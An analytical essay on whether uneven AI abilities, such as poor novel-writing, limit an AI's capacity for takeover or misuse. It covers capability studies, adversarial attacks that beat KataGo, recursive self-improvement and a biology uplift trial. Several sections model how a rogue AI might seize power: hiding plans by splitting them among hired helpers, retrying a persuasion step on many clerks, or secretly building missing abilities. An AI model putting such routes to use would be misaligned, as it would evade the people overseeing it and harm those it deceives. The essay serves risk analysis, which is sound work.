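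He also found that once he subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation beneath that factor. But that average isn't evidence of specialisation, because subtracting something close to the average of five scores forces the remainders to add up to about zero, which alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The individual pairs may be more informative. What remained of the graduate-level science scores correlated positively with competition mathematics and negatively with school arithmetic, so there may be separate skills beneath the general factor.

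### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same test scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities, and the scores still rise together.

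In the deep world, training a model only on code would also make it better at writing fiction. In the contingent world, its fiction would improve only if the company also worked on fiction, and a company that earned most of its money from programmers might neglect that work for years.

Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic, which makes them, had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on practice material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if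 all skills improved together. But the material might turn out to improve other skills as well.

A good test would be an unusual task that developers had not trained for. If models' scores on it rose with their general ability, that would be evidence for the deep world. Fiction isn't ideal, because language models have been trained on enormous numbers of novels. But as far as is publicly known, hardly anyone has trained them by having them write whole novels and rewarding the best ones.

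### Jagged profiles

The correlations compare models with one another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure of how much a model's abilities vary by human standards. For each task, the measure subtracts the average human score from the model's score, divides by the human standard deviation, and caps the result at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results. A model scores 0 if it beats humans by the same margin at everything or trails them by the same margin at everything.

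Their worked example uses the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics, compared with humans | Visual puzzles, compared with humans | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

Google's newer model was better at both tasks and less jagged, because it had improved more at its weaker one. Two tests can't show a general trend, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the example is simplified. The human samples are also quite different. People who enter the AIME are much better at mathematics than most adults, so a comparison with ordinary adults would make Gemini look more jagged. Both tests also have ceilings, which newer models are already close to reaching. A model with full marks on both would score +2.50 and +1.57, with an index of 0.47, however uneven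 its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure.

Morris and colleagues think a jagged system can be more or less dangerous than a smooth one. A system with superhuman coding and little common sense could cause accidents or help criminals. But it might need people to fill its gaps, which would make it less likely than a smooth system to escape control. They note that planning a biological attack, for example, takes a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They therefore want to track a model's minimum level of general ability as well as its peaks, since raising that minimum makes dangerous peaks more useful. On this account, System A might be dangerous even if it wrote novels at 0.6 of the best novelist's level, but much less so if it were similarly weak at everything outside its four strengths.

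The AI evaluation organisation METR measures AI ability against human working time instead of human scores. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Domain | 50% time horizon of the best models in 2025 | Doubling time |
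|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured in a different way | About 20 months |

A hundredfold gap in horizon greatly changes the chance of success on a given task. In METR's model, a system with horizon *h* has a 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))) chance of completing a task of length *t*, where β is typically about 0.6. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, 35% when the task is twice as long, and about 2% when it is a hundred times as long. So a model that could do half of all two-hour programming jobs might do only one in fifty two-hour jobs that involved navigating a desktop interface.

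The figures for computer use are shaky, though, partly because METR had little data on domains with short horizons. OSWorld, the paper that introduced the desktop benchmark of the same name, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which is a different problem from being unable to plan. Clicking has since improved a great deal. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, slightly more than the 72% that people had managed on the original. Most of those tasks take a person only minutes, so this doesn't show that computer use has caught up with programming on longer jobs.

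By late 2026, AI was very strong at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Computers had checked many, but not all, of the manuscripts line by line. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that between 2023 and 2026, AI passed expert human results on a growing number of tasks, but these were bounded, clearly specified and possible to grade. Writing a novel is perhaps bounded, but it is neither clearly specified nor possible to grade.

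*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) breaks performance down into more basic abilities. Language, general knowledge and social cognition were among the strongest, and planning, simulating actions, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of out-of-sight objects were among the weakest. The order was much the same for every system tested. These results count against the expectation that AI will master strategy first and fiction last, because writing novels seems to draw on the strong abilities, while strategy requires some of the weak ones.

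### How long a gap might last

If two domains improve at the same rate, a hundredfold gap in time horizon stays hundredfold, but the lagging domain will eventually reach the leading domain's current level. Getting there takes log₂(100) = 6.64 doublings. That is about 27 months at four months per doubling, which METR considered possible for 2024, and about 47 months at seven months per doubling, its rounded figure for the longer run. METR (2026) gives the longer-run doubling time as 196 days, which would shorten the delay to about 43 months.

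| Gap | Delay at a 4-month doubling time | Delay at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 40 times | 21 months | 37 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 70 months |

Two to four years is a long time in politics, even though it is short in the history of technology. If AI's programming ability became dangerous at a time horizon of one month, while its horizon on some harmless skill was a hundred times shorter, a law that waited for both to reach one month would take effect two to four years late.

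Much depends on the assumption of equal growth. If the slower domain doubled only every 20 months, as Tesla's self-driving software did, a hundredfold increase would take about 11 years. A lagging domain could also catch up, since a company that notices a weakness can work on it. METR found steady exponential growth or better in every domain it examined, but it warns that its benchmarks may over-represent domains where progress is fast. The benchmarks mostly leave out nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

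In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is now hard to measure how far ahead the fastest domains are. Nobody seems to have measured a time horizon for fiction.

### AI fiction in short passages

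In 2016, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list, a question AI Impacts has repeated in later surveys. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2049. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, at about the same time. AI reached that level in mathematics about 25 years earlier than they expected. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

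It's harder to tell whether AI can write a bestseller, partly because an author who has used it heavily may not admit it. Bestseller status is also a strange standard, because a book can sell on its author's fame or its publisher's advertising, and many bestsellers are not "extremely good novels" in Amodei's sense. An AI could meet the survey's standard and still write far worse than the best novelists, as System A does.

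Controlled studies avoid some of these problems by hiding who wrote what, but most use short texts. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten experts to judge 48 short stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by AI, on 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity. The AI stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as the professional ones. In *Pron vs Prompt*, a Spanish-led contest from the same year, GPT-4 and the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron wrote short texts to the same titles. Literary critics and scholars judged the texts, and Pron won easily. Both studies used models that are several generations old.

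A later study shows how quickly such results can change. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and three AI systems write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. A total of 159 experts and ordinary readers then chose between pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

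When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and anything below 1 means a preference for the human passages. Ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style. Training the model and producing the text cost a median of $81 per author.

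This is good evidence for the contingent world, because the same company's model went from losing to winning through specific training, without any general improvement in the underlying model. It also weakens the case for treating poor fiction as a stable sign of how advanced a system is. A developer could remove that sign for one author for the price of a few hardbacks, without making the model any better at hacking.

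But the task was to imitate an admired novelist, and Amodei presumably had more than imitation in mind. An AI that writes 450 words in a novelist's style can take its voice, subjects and habits of phrase from someone who spent decades developing them.

Readers can also prefer writing that has less literary merit. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed non-experts poems by ten famous poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, alongside imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers couldn't reliably tell them apart, and on average they rated the imitations more highly. Porter and Machery suspect that this was because the AI poems were easier to understand. If so, the result shows that AI can produce verse people enjoy, which matters to a publisher, but it is weak evidence that an early chatbot wrote better poetry than Shakespeare. Experts share fashions and often disagree,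 but their judgement is closer to what people usually mean by an extremely good novel.

### From passages to whole books

A novel of 100,000 words contains about 222 passages of 450 words. Suppose each passage has a 99% chance of fitting everything before it, and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole book contains no contradiction is then 0.99^222, or about 11%. At 99.9% per passage, it rises to about 80%. A system could therefore write individual passages that readers can't fault and still fail to write a consistent book.

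Human novelists make such mistakes too and fix most of them by rereading. An AI can reread its draft in minutes, so the calculation underestimates any system that revises. Revision can't easily fix a book whose plot never had a point, or one whose 222 good passages don't build to anything.

METR distinguishes a long task from many short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A novel doesn't divide so easily, since the last chapter depends on hundreds of choices in the earlier ones. If a novel takes a person 1,000 hours, it is more than 60 times as long as the longest horizon that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Going from that horizon to 1,000 hours would take about six doublings, or two years at the faster rate, but only if AI's horizon in fiction had kept up with its horizon in software.

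There are reasons to expect novel-writing to lag behind other AI abilities. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always inexpensive to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. A computer can check within seconds whether a program works, but a person takes six to seven hours to read a novel, so reading a million practice novels would take well over six million hours. Another AI could do the reading, but then the novels would become good by that AI's standards. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, which is almost the only way to judge a novel, than when a program checks it.

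### Does a strategist need a novelist's abilities?

Some political careers support the view that novel-writing is irrelevant to power. Winston Churchill published one novel, *Savrola*, and later said that he had consistently urged his friends not to read it, but a poor novel was no reason to think him a weak opponent. Mario Vargas Llosa, who later won the Nobel Prize in Literature, ran for president of Peru in 1990 and lost to Alberto Fujimori, a university administrator few people had heard of months earlier.

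The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Churchill was only mildly bad at writing novels. His novel has a plot, characters with motives and an ending that follows from the beginning. An AI that couldn't manage that much might lack something a strategist needs. A plan to gain control of a company over three years also has to stay consistent, and the planner has to predict how the finance director will react to being passed over for promotion.

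So it matters why an AI's novels are bad.

| What is wrong with the novel | A likely cause | Would the same weakness hinder a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| A character who died in chapter 3 answers the door in chapter 20 | Losing track of facts over a long task | Yes, unless the plan is short |
| A mystery builds for 300 pages and has no solution | Poor planning | Yes |
| A wife forgives a betrayal that no real person would forgive | Poor understanding of people | Yes, wherever the plan depends on people |
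| Every sunset is golden and every silence is heavy | Poor taste in prose | Hardly |

Readers' most common complaints about AI fiction, such as clichés and sameness, are mainly about style, the last row of the table. The 2025 study suggests that extra training can remove many of these faults. The other kinds of fault are harder to see in 450 words, so studies of short passages mostly test style, which matters least for gaining power.

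Even a well-constructed novel is an imperfect test of strategy. The author decides what every character does, and even a surprising decision only has to seem believable afterwards. A strategist has to predict the decisions of opponents who act independently. Experiments on persuasion, in which real people can refuse, would tell us more about whether an AI understands people well enough to manipulate them.

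Fiction may still be informative about long-range strategy, because both are hard to practise. A three-year plan takes three years to succeed or fail, and when it fails, people disagree about why. If companies can't train their models well on novels because good feedback is slow, costly and disputed, they may have the same trouble with strategy. Hacking is easier to practise because an intruder either gets in or doesn't. The abilities that help an AI gain power would then arrive at different times, with hacking and much of AI research early and long-range strategy late, perhaps around the same time as good novels. Simulated companies and strategy games could provide faster practice, but it is unclear how much of what a system learned there would carry over to real people.

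The one-factor model gives a numerical estimate of how reassuring an AI's bad novels should be. Suppose an AI is 2 standard deviations above the average AI at hacking and 1 below it at novel-writing, and nobody has been able to test its long-range strategy. Hacking and strategy both have a loading of 0.8 on the common factor.

| What the forecaster knows | Best guess for strategy |
|---|---|
| Hacking score only | 1.28 |
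| Both scores, if novels also have a loading of 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Both scores, if novels have a loading of 0.2 | 1.20 |

If novel-writing has a high loading on general ability, the bad novels suggest that the system's general ability is lower than you would infer from its hacking, and the estimate drops by more than two-thirds. The estimate barely moves if the loading is low, because the novels are then weak evidence about anything except novel-writing. Either way, the system is still as good at hacking as the forecaster has already measured.

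The loading for whole novels is unknown. Estimating it would require a few dozen AI models of different strengths, none specially trained on fiction, to write complete books. People would then be paid to read the books to the end without being told who wrote them. At seven hours a book, three readers for each of 40 novels would need 840 hours in total, which is affordable. It would be harder to get the readers to identify whether a book failed because of its plot, characters or prose.

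## Whether a missing ability can be bought, replaced or built

Suppose an AI's novels fail because it misunderstands people. That weakness would also be a handicap in a struggle for power, but the AI might be able to pay someone who understands people well, or choose plans that don't require predicting anybody. If it were good enough at AI research, it could build a system without the weakness. A gap in an AI's abilities is reassuring only if none of these workarounds would succeed.

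### Hiring help and using other strengths

Hiring works best when the buyer can check the result. An AI that pays someone to solve a Rubik's Cube can see whether the colours match, and one that pays a criminal for a stolen password can try it. Political advice is harder to buy, because telling a good adviser from a bad one takes some of the skill the buyer lacks. The AI could look at an adviser's record, as people do, but success in politics depends a lot on luck.

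An AI that relies on human helpers also risks revealing its plan to them. It can hide the plan by dividing it into routine jobs, since someone paid to rent a warehouse doesn't need to know what it is for. But each extra helper is another person who might become curious or call the police.

Using a different ability avoids that risk. Deep Blue probably understood chess positions less well than Kasparov did, but it examined about 200 million of them a second and won anyway. An AI could similarly make up for poor research judgement by testing more ideas. Suppose 30% of an experienced scientist's ideas work and only 5% of an AI's do. If the AI tests twenty ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Because this takes twenty experiments, the method is much better suited to making a program faster, where tests are easy to run and failures do no harm, than to planning a coup.

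### The weakest link

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer models production as a set of tasks. He named the model after the rubber seals that failed in the cold in 1986, causing the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart shortly after launch. The value of the product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad mistake can ruin it. A firm in this model can't replace one skilled worker with several unskilled ones, whereas in the chess case quantity made up for quality.

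Suppose a plan for gaining power has ten steps that must all succeed. Each step independently has a 95% chance of success.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps at 95% | 0.95^10 | 60% |
| One step falls to 20% | 0.95^9 × 0.2 | 13% |
| The AI hires someone who does that step at 80% | 0.95^9 × 0.8 | 50% |
| The AI tries the 13% plan up to five times | 1 − (1 − 0.126)^5 | 49% |

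Getting better at the other nine steps would hardly help, because even if the AI did them perfectly, the plan would work only 20% of the time. An AI therefore can't make up for a weakness just by improving its strengths, but it can recover most of the lost chance of success by hiring help or trying again.

The 49% depends on two assumptions that favor the AI. The first is that nobody stops the AI after a failed attempt. If half of its failures exposed it and prevented further attempts, its chance of success over five attempts would be 22%, and even a hundred attempts wouldn't raise that noticeably. The second is that the attempts are independent. The AI might instead be able to complete its weak step against only one bank in five. Then, if it picked a bank at random and attacked it five times, its chance of success would be at most 20%.

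Repeating a single step is often easier than repeating a whole plan. Suppose the weak step is persuading a clerk to reset a password, and each clerk has a 20% chance of agreeing. If the AI can approach twenty clerks, it has a 99% chance of persuading at least one, so the weakness hardly matters. Criminals who send fraudulent emails to thousands of people already rely on repeated attempts. But if one in ten of the clerks who refused raised the alarm, the AI's chance of getting a password before any alarm would fall to 71%.

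An AI can't quietly retry a failed attempt to seize a power station, as it could a failed phone call. A weakness at such a visible step therefore protects people much better than a weakness at making phone calls, even if the AI scores equally badly on tests of both.

The steps are unlikely to be independent either, since a security team that notices one will make the others harder. The 95% is presumably the AI's success rate in ordinary conditions, and it could be far lower against opponents looking for its weaknesses.

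### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Go provides the best evidence on this. Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games came from research by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network about any position to predict its replies.

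The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and it took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo did. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the search against the repaired program and found a worse weakness. The new attacker, trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%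 for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker was bad at Go and lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong player, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

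KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring to its training. That nearly eliminated the original attack, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested more thorough defences, each time training new attackers against the defended program.

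| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the ring in training, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, against a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| More examples, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

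The 91% came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The other attackers in the table all used variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences between these variations, and a novice can learn to defend against them, but each one worked against the program again. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network, which also lost to the ring. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat.

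The defences had some effect, as attackers won less often when the defended programs searched further. Wang and colleagues think that much more of this defensive training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. They also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should have been an easy case for the defender, because KataGo was far above human level and had learned entirely by competing.

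### Blind spots on both sides

People resisting an AI could search for its blind spots in the same way. The developer would be well placed to do this, since it has the model and can test as many copies as it can run. Copies also share their weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one should defeat the others. But the Go attackers played against a program that never learned from its defeats, and an AI that updated itself after each defeat would be harder to beat again. People also can't rehearse a takeover thousands of times, as the Go attackers could rehearse a game.

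Humans have blind spots too. They trust familiar voices, reuse passwords and obey urgent messages that seem to come from their boss. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people are bad at noticing false claims. An AI could look for weaknesses like these, and they would be slow to fix. A company can retrain a model in weeks, but people still fall for fraud after decades of warnings from their banks.

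People are partly protected because they differ from one another and can't be copied. An AI can't practise on a central bank's staff a million times before the real attempt, and what fools one official may not fool the next. How much this helps depends on the bank's rules. If any one official can approve a transfer, the AI needs to fool only the most gullible, but if three must approve it, one sceptic among them can stop it.

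The Go results are therefore also evidence against waiting until an AI is superhuman at strategy before worrying about it. The attacker had no general skill at Go, yet it beat a far stronger player by finding one weakness. Similarly, an AI well below the best human organisations at strategy might do enormous harm if it found a flaw shared by most of the world's computers, although it would need more than one exploit to turn that into lasting control.

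### Building the missing ability

AI research is the one skill that might supply all the others, and developers are already handing a lot of it to AI. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index also measures who leads the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its projects to AI without finishing them any sooner. Outsiders can't easily check whether AI is speeding up the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies, which have a commercial interest in what it shows.

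Research can also be held back by a single step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a team spent 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it, writing code ten times as fast would make the team only about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if writing took no time, the team would be only five times as fast.

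Whether AI could go on to improve itself quickly depends on how much progress extra research produces. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* asks whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling in quality lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who can then produce another doubling.

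Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that companies could check. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more human researchers or computing power. In their model, that happens when:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

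They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

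Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, and a 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but they think the gain per point has been rising.

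The margin is smaller than it looks, because their threefold figure for algorithms comes from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. They also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year that covers every stage, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But that gain is based on the engineers' fourfold estimate of productivity, which they consider very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be about 4%, below the threshold with either figure for algorithms.

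Even if the feedback occurred, it might not supply the missing ability, because it requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. An AI could get rapidly better at making programs run faster without getting much better at judging people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think an acceleration confined to tasks that are easy to check is more likely in the near term than a general one.

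They also expect "growth spurts" that run out. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second's cost to $5 million reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Cutting it again to $500,000 saves only another $4.5 million, and the total stays above $50 million until AI improves the first process too. Genewein and colleagues also expect some kind of limit to slow the growth eventually, though they say nobody knows at what point.

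Other abilities can be slow to learn because the necessary experience takes time to gather. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan says he thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases at work, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks. Long-range strategy may be slow to learn for the same reason.

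However, research might also find a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues say such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects something like it. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI agents probably couldn't yet keep AI research going without humans, and would get stuck within weeks. But she expects them to manage it within the next couple of years, and perhaps three years after that, she expects human involvement to hinder the research. The resulting systems could then learn new skills, including operating robots, with orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.

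An AI that wanted to build a missing ability in secret would need a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with 10% going to final training runs. An AI would find it hard to take that much without anyone noticing. It would also have to ensure that its successor shared its goals, which human developers haven't learned to do reliably with AI. The company itself seems more likely to supply the ability, because customers had complained that it was missing.

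### Work that needs hands

Physical work is probably the hardest gap to fill. An AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people do most of the work of providing these. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks when AI could manage without people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if the systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died.

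At first, AI systems would have to maintain power stations and data centres. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and find new materials when the old ones ran short. Cotra thinks AI might reach this point within five years and is more likely than not to reach it within ten. Her definition depends on what companies have installed as well as what AI could do, so AI capable of running a power station wouldn't count if humans still ran them all.

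In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee give estimates that differ by decades. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks there is a less than 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee differ partly on whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem, in which case progress in AI research would carry over to physical work. Lee points to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control, and to the body's ability to repair itself and work for decades. Even a clever robot is useless to most businesses if its elbow motor wears out every week. Six years before the conversation, Lee had written about small delivery robots that already seemed to work well. The company that makes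 them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

Even if humanoid robots become capable enough, making enough of them would take years. Suppose factories make 10,000 capable robots this year and double their output every year. If none wears out, they will have made about ten million in ten years and 100 million in a little over thirteen. If output triples every year instead, they will reach 100 million in about nine. Cotra's date is therefore possible with humanoid robots only if production grows very fast or the AI population needs fewer robots. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks developing such machines could take decades.

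Another difficulty is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Workers in Taiwan know things that the manuals may not mention, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

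Lee also expects people to keep doing the last 1% of the work for a long time. It is often cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the factory floor and pay a person to bring it parts than to build a robot that can do both. Those people have to be spread around the world, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there.

But an AI that wanted to rule people rather than kill them all wouldn't have to be self-sufficient, just as kings haven't had to harvest their own grain. Cotra says it's plausible that AI systems could hold power securely while humans still did essential physical jobs, and that the systems could persuade or force people to build whatever else they needed. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

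The number of people an AI depends on therefore matters. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. To rule while depending on that many people, an AI would have to keep much of the world economy running, and a general strike could cripple the AI. If it needed only a few thousand, she points out, volunteers or people acting under threat might be enough.

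## Which harms need which abilities

The abilities an AI needs to do harm depend on the harm and on who else takes part. An epidemic, a coup and a slow loss of human influence do not all require the same abilities. A criminal who uses AI can carry boxes, open a bank account and choose the goal himself, so the AI has to supply only the abilities he lacks.

### Misuse through a single domain

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues in *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* that an AI with expertise in one dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster. A malicious biologist who wants a new weapon needs a model to be good at biology, not at writing novels or running companies. Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

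When a rogue AI acts alone, one weak step can ruin the plan. In misuse, a person can take over the weak steps, so how much the AI has to do depends on that person's skill. A trained virologist already has the lab skills and may need only an idea or a correction. A beginner has to learn nearly everything, and the AI has to teach it through a screen.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI could help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without guidance on five tasks, including growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its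 genetic sequence. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on the main measure.

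So few people in either group finished that we can't conclude from this that AI is useless to beginners. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results slightly favour AI. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They did that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

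The benefit was small even though the models had beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what careful handling looks like. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. An AI can therefore be superhuman at answering questions about laboratory work without being much good at teaching it. The trial didn't test anyone like Transformer's malicious biologist, who remains a worry because an expert could discard the bad suggestions and use the good ones.

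The trial may also have made the work easier or harder than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to get without arousing suspicion. But they allowed only eight weeks, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. No similar trial with models from 2026 seems to have been published.

Even a modest improvement could matter if it changes how many people try. If 100 people a year attempt to make a dangerous virus and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, one succeeds every ten years on average. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, one succeeds about every seven years. If AI also leads ten times as many people to try, because the early steps no longer look hopeless, one succeeds about every nine months. The trial measured only the change in each person's chances, though its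 AI group started more of the tasks.

The AI in this example doesn't have to be superhuman, and making it better in other fields would hardly change the danger. The safeguards are therefore specific to biology. Developers can block dangerous biology questions and check who gets access to the unfiltered models, and companies that sell DNA can screen orders. Order screening applies at the stage that Hong and colleagues left out, where an attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials.

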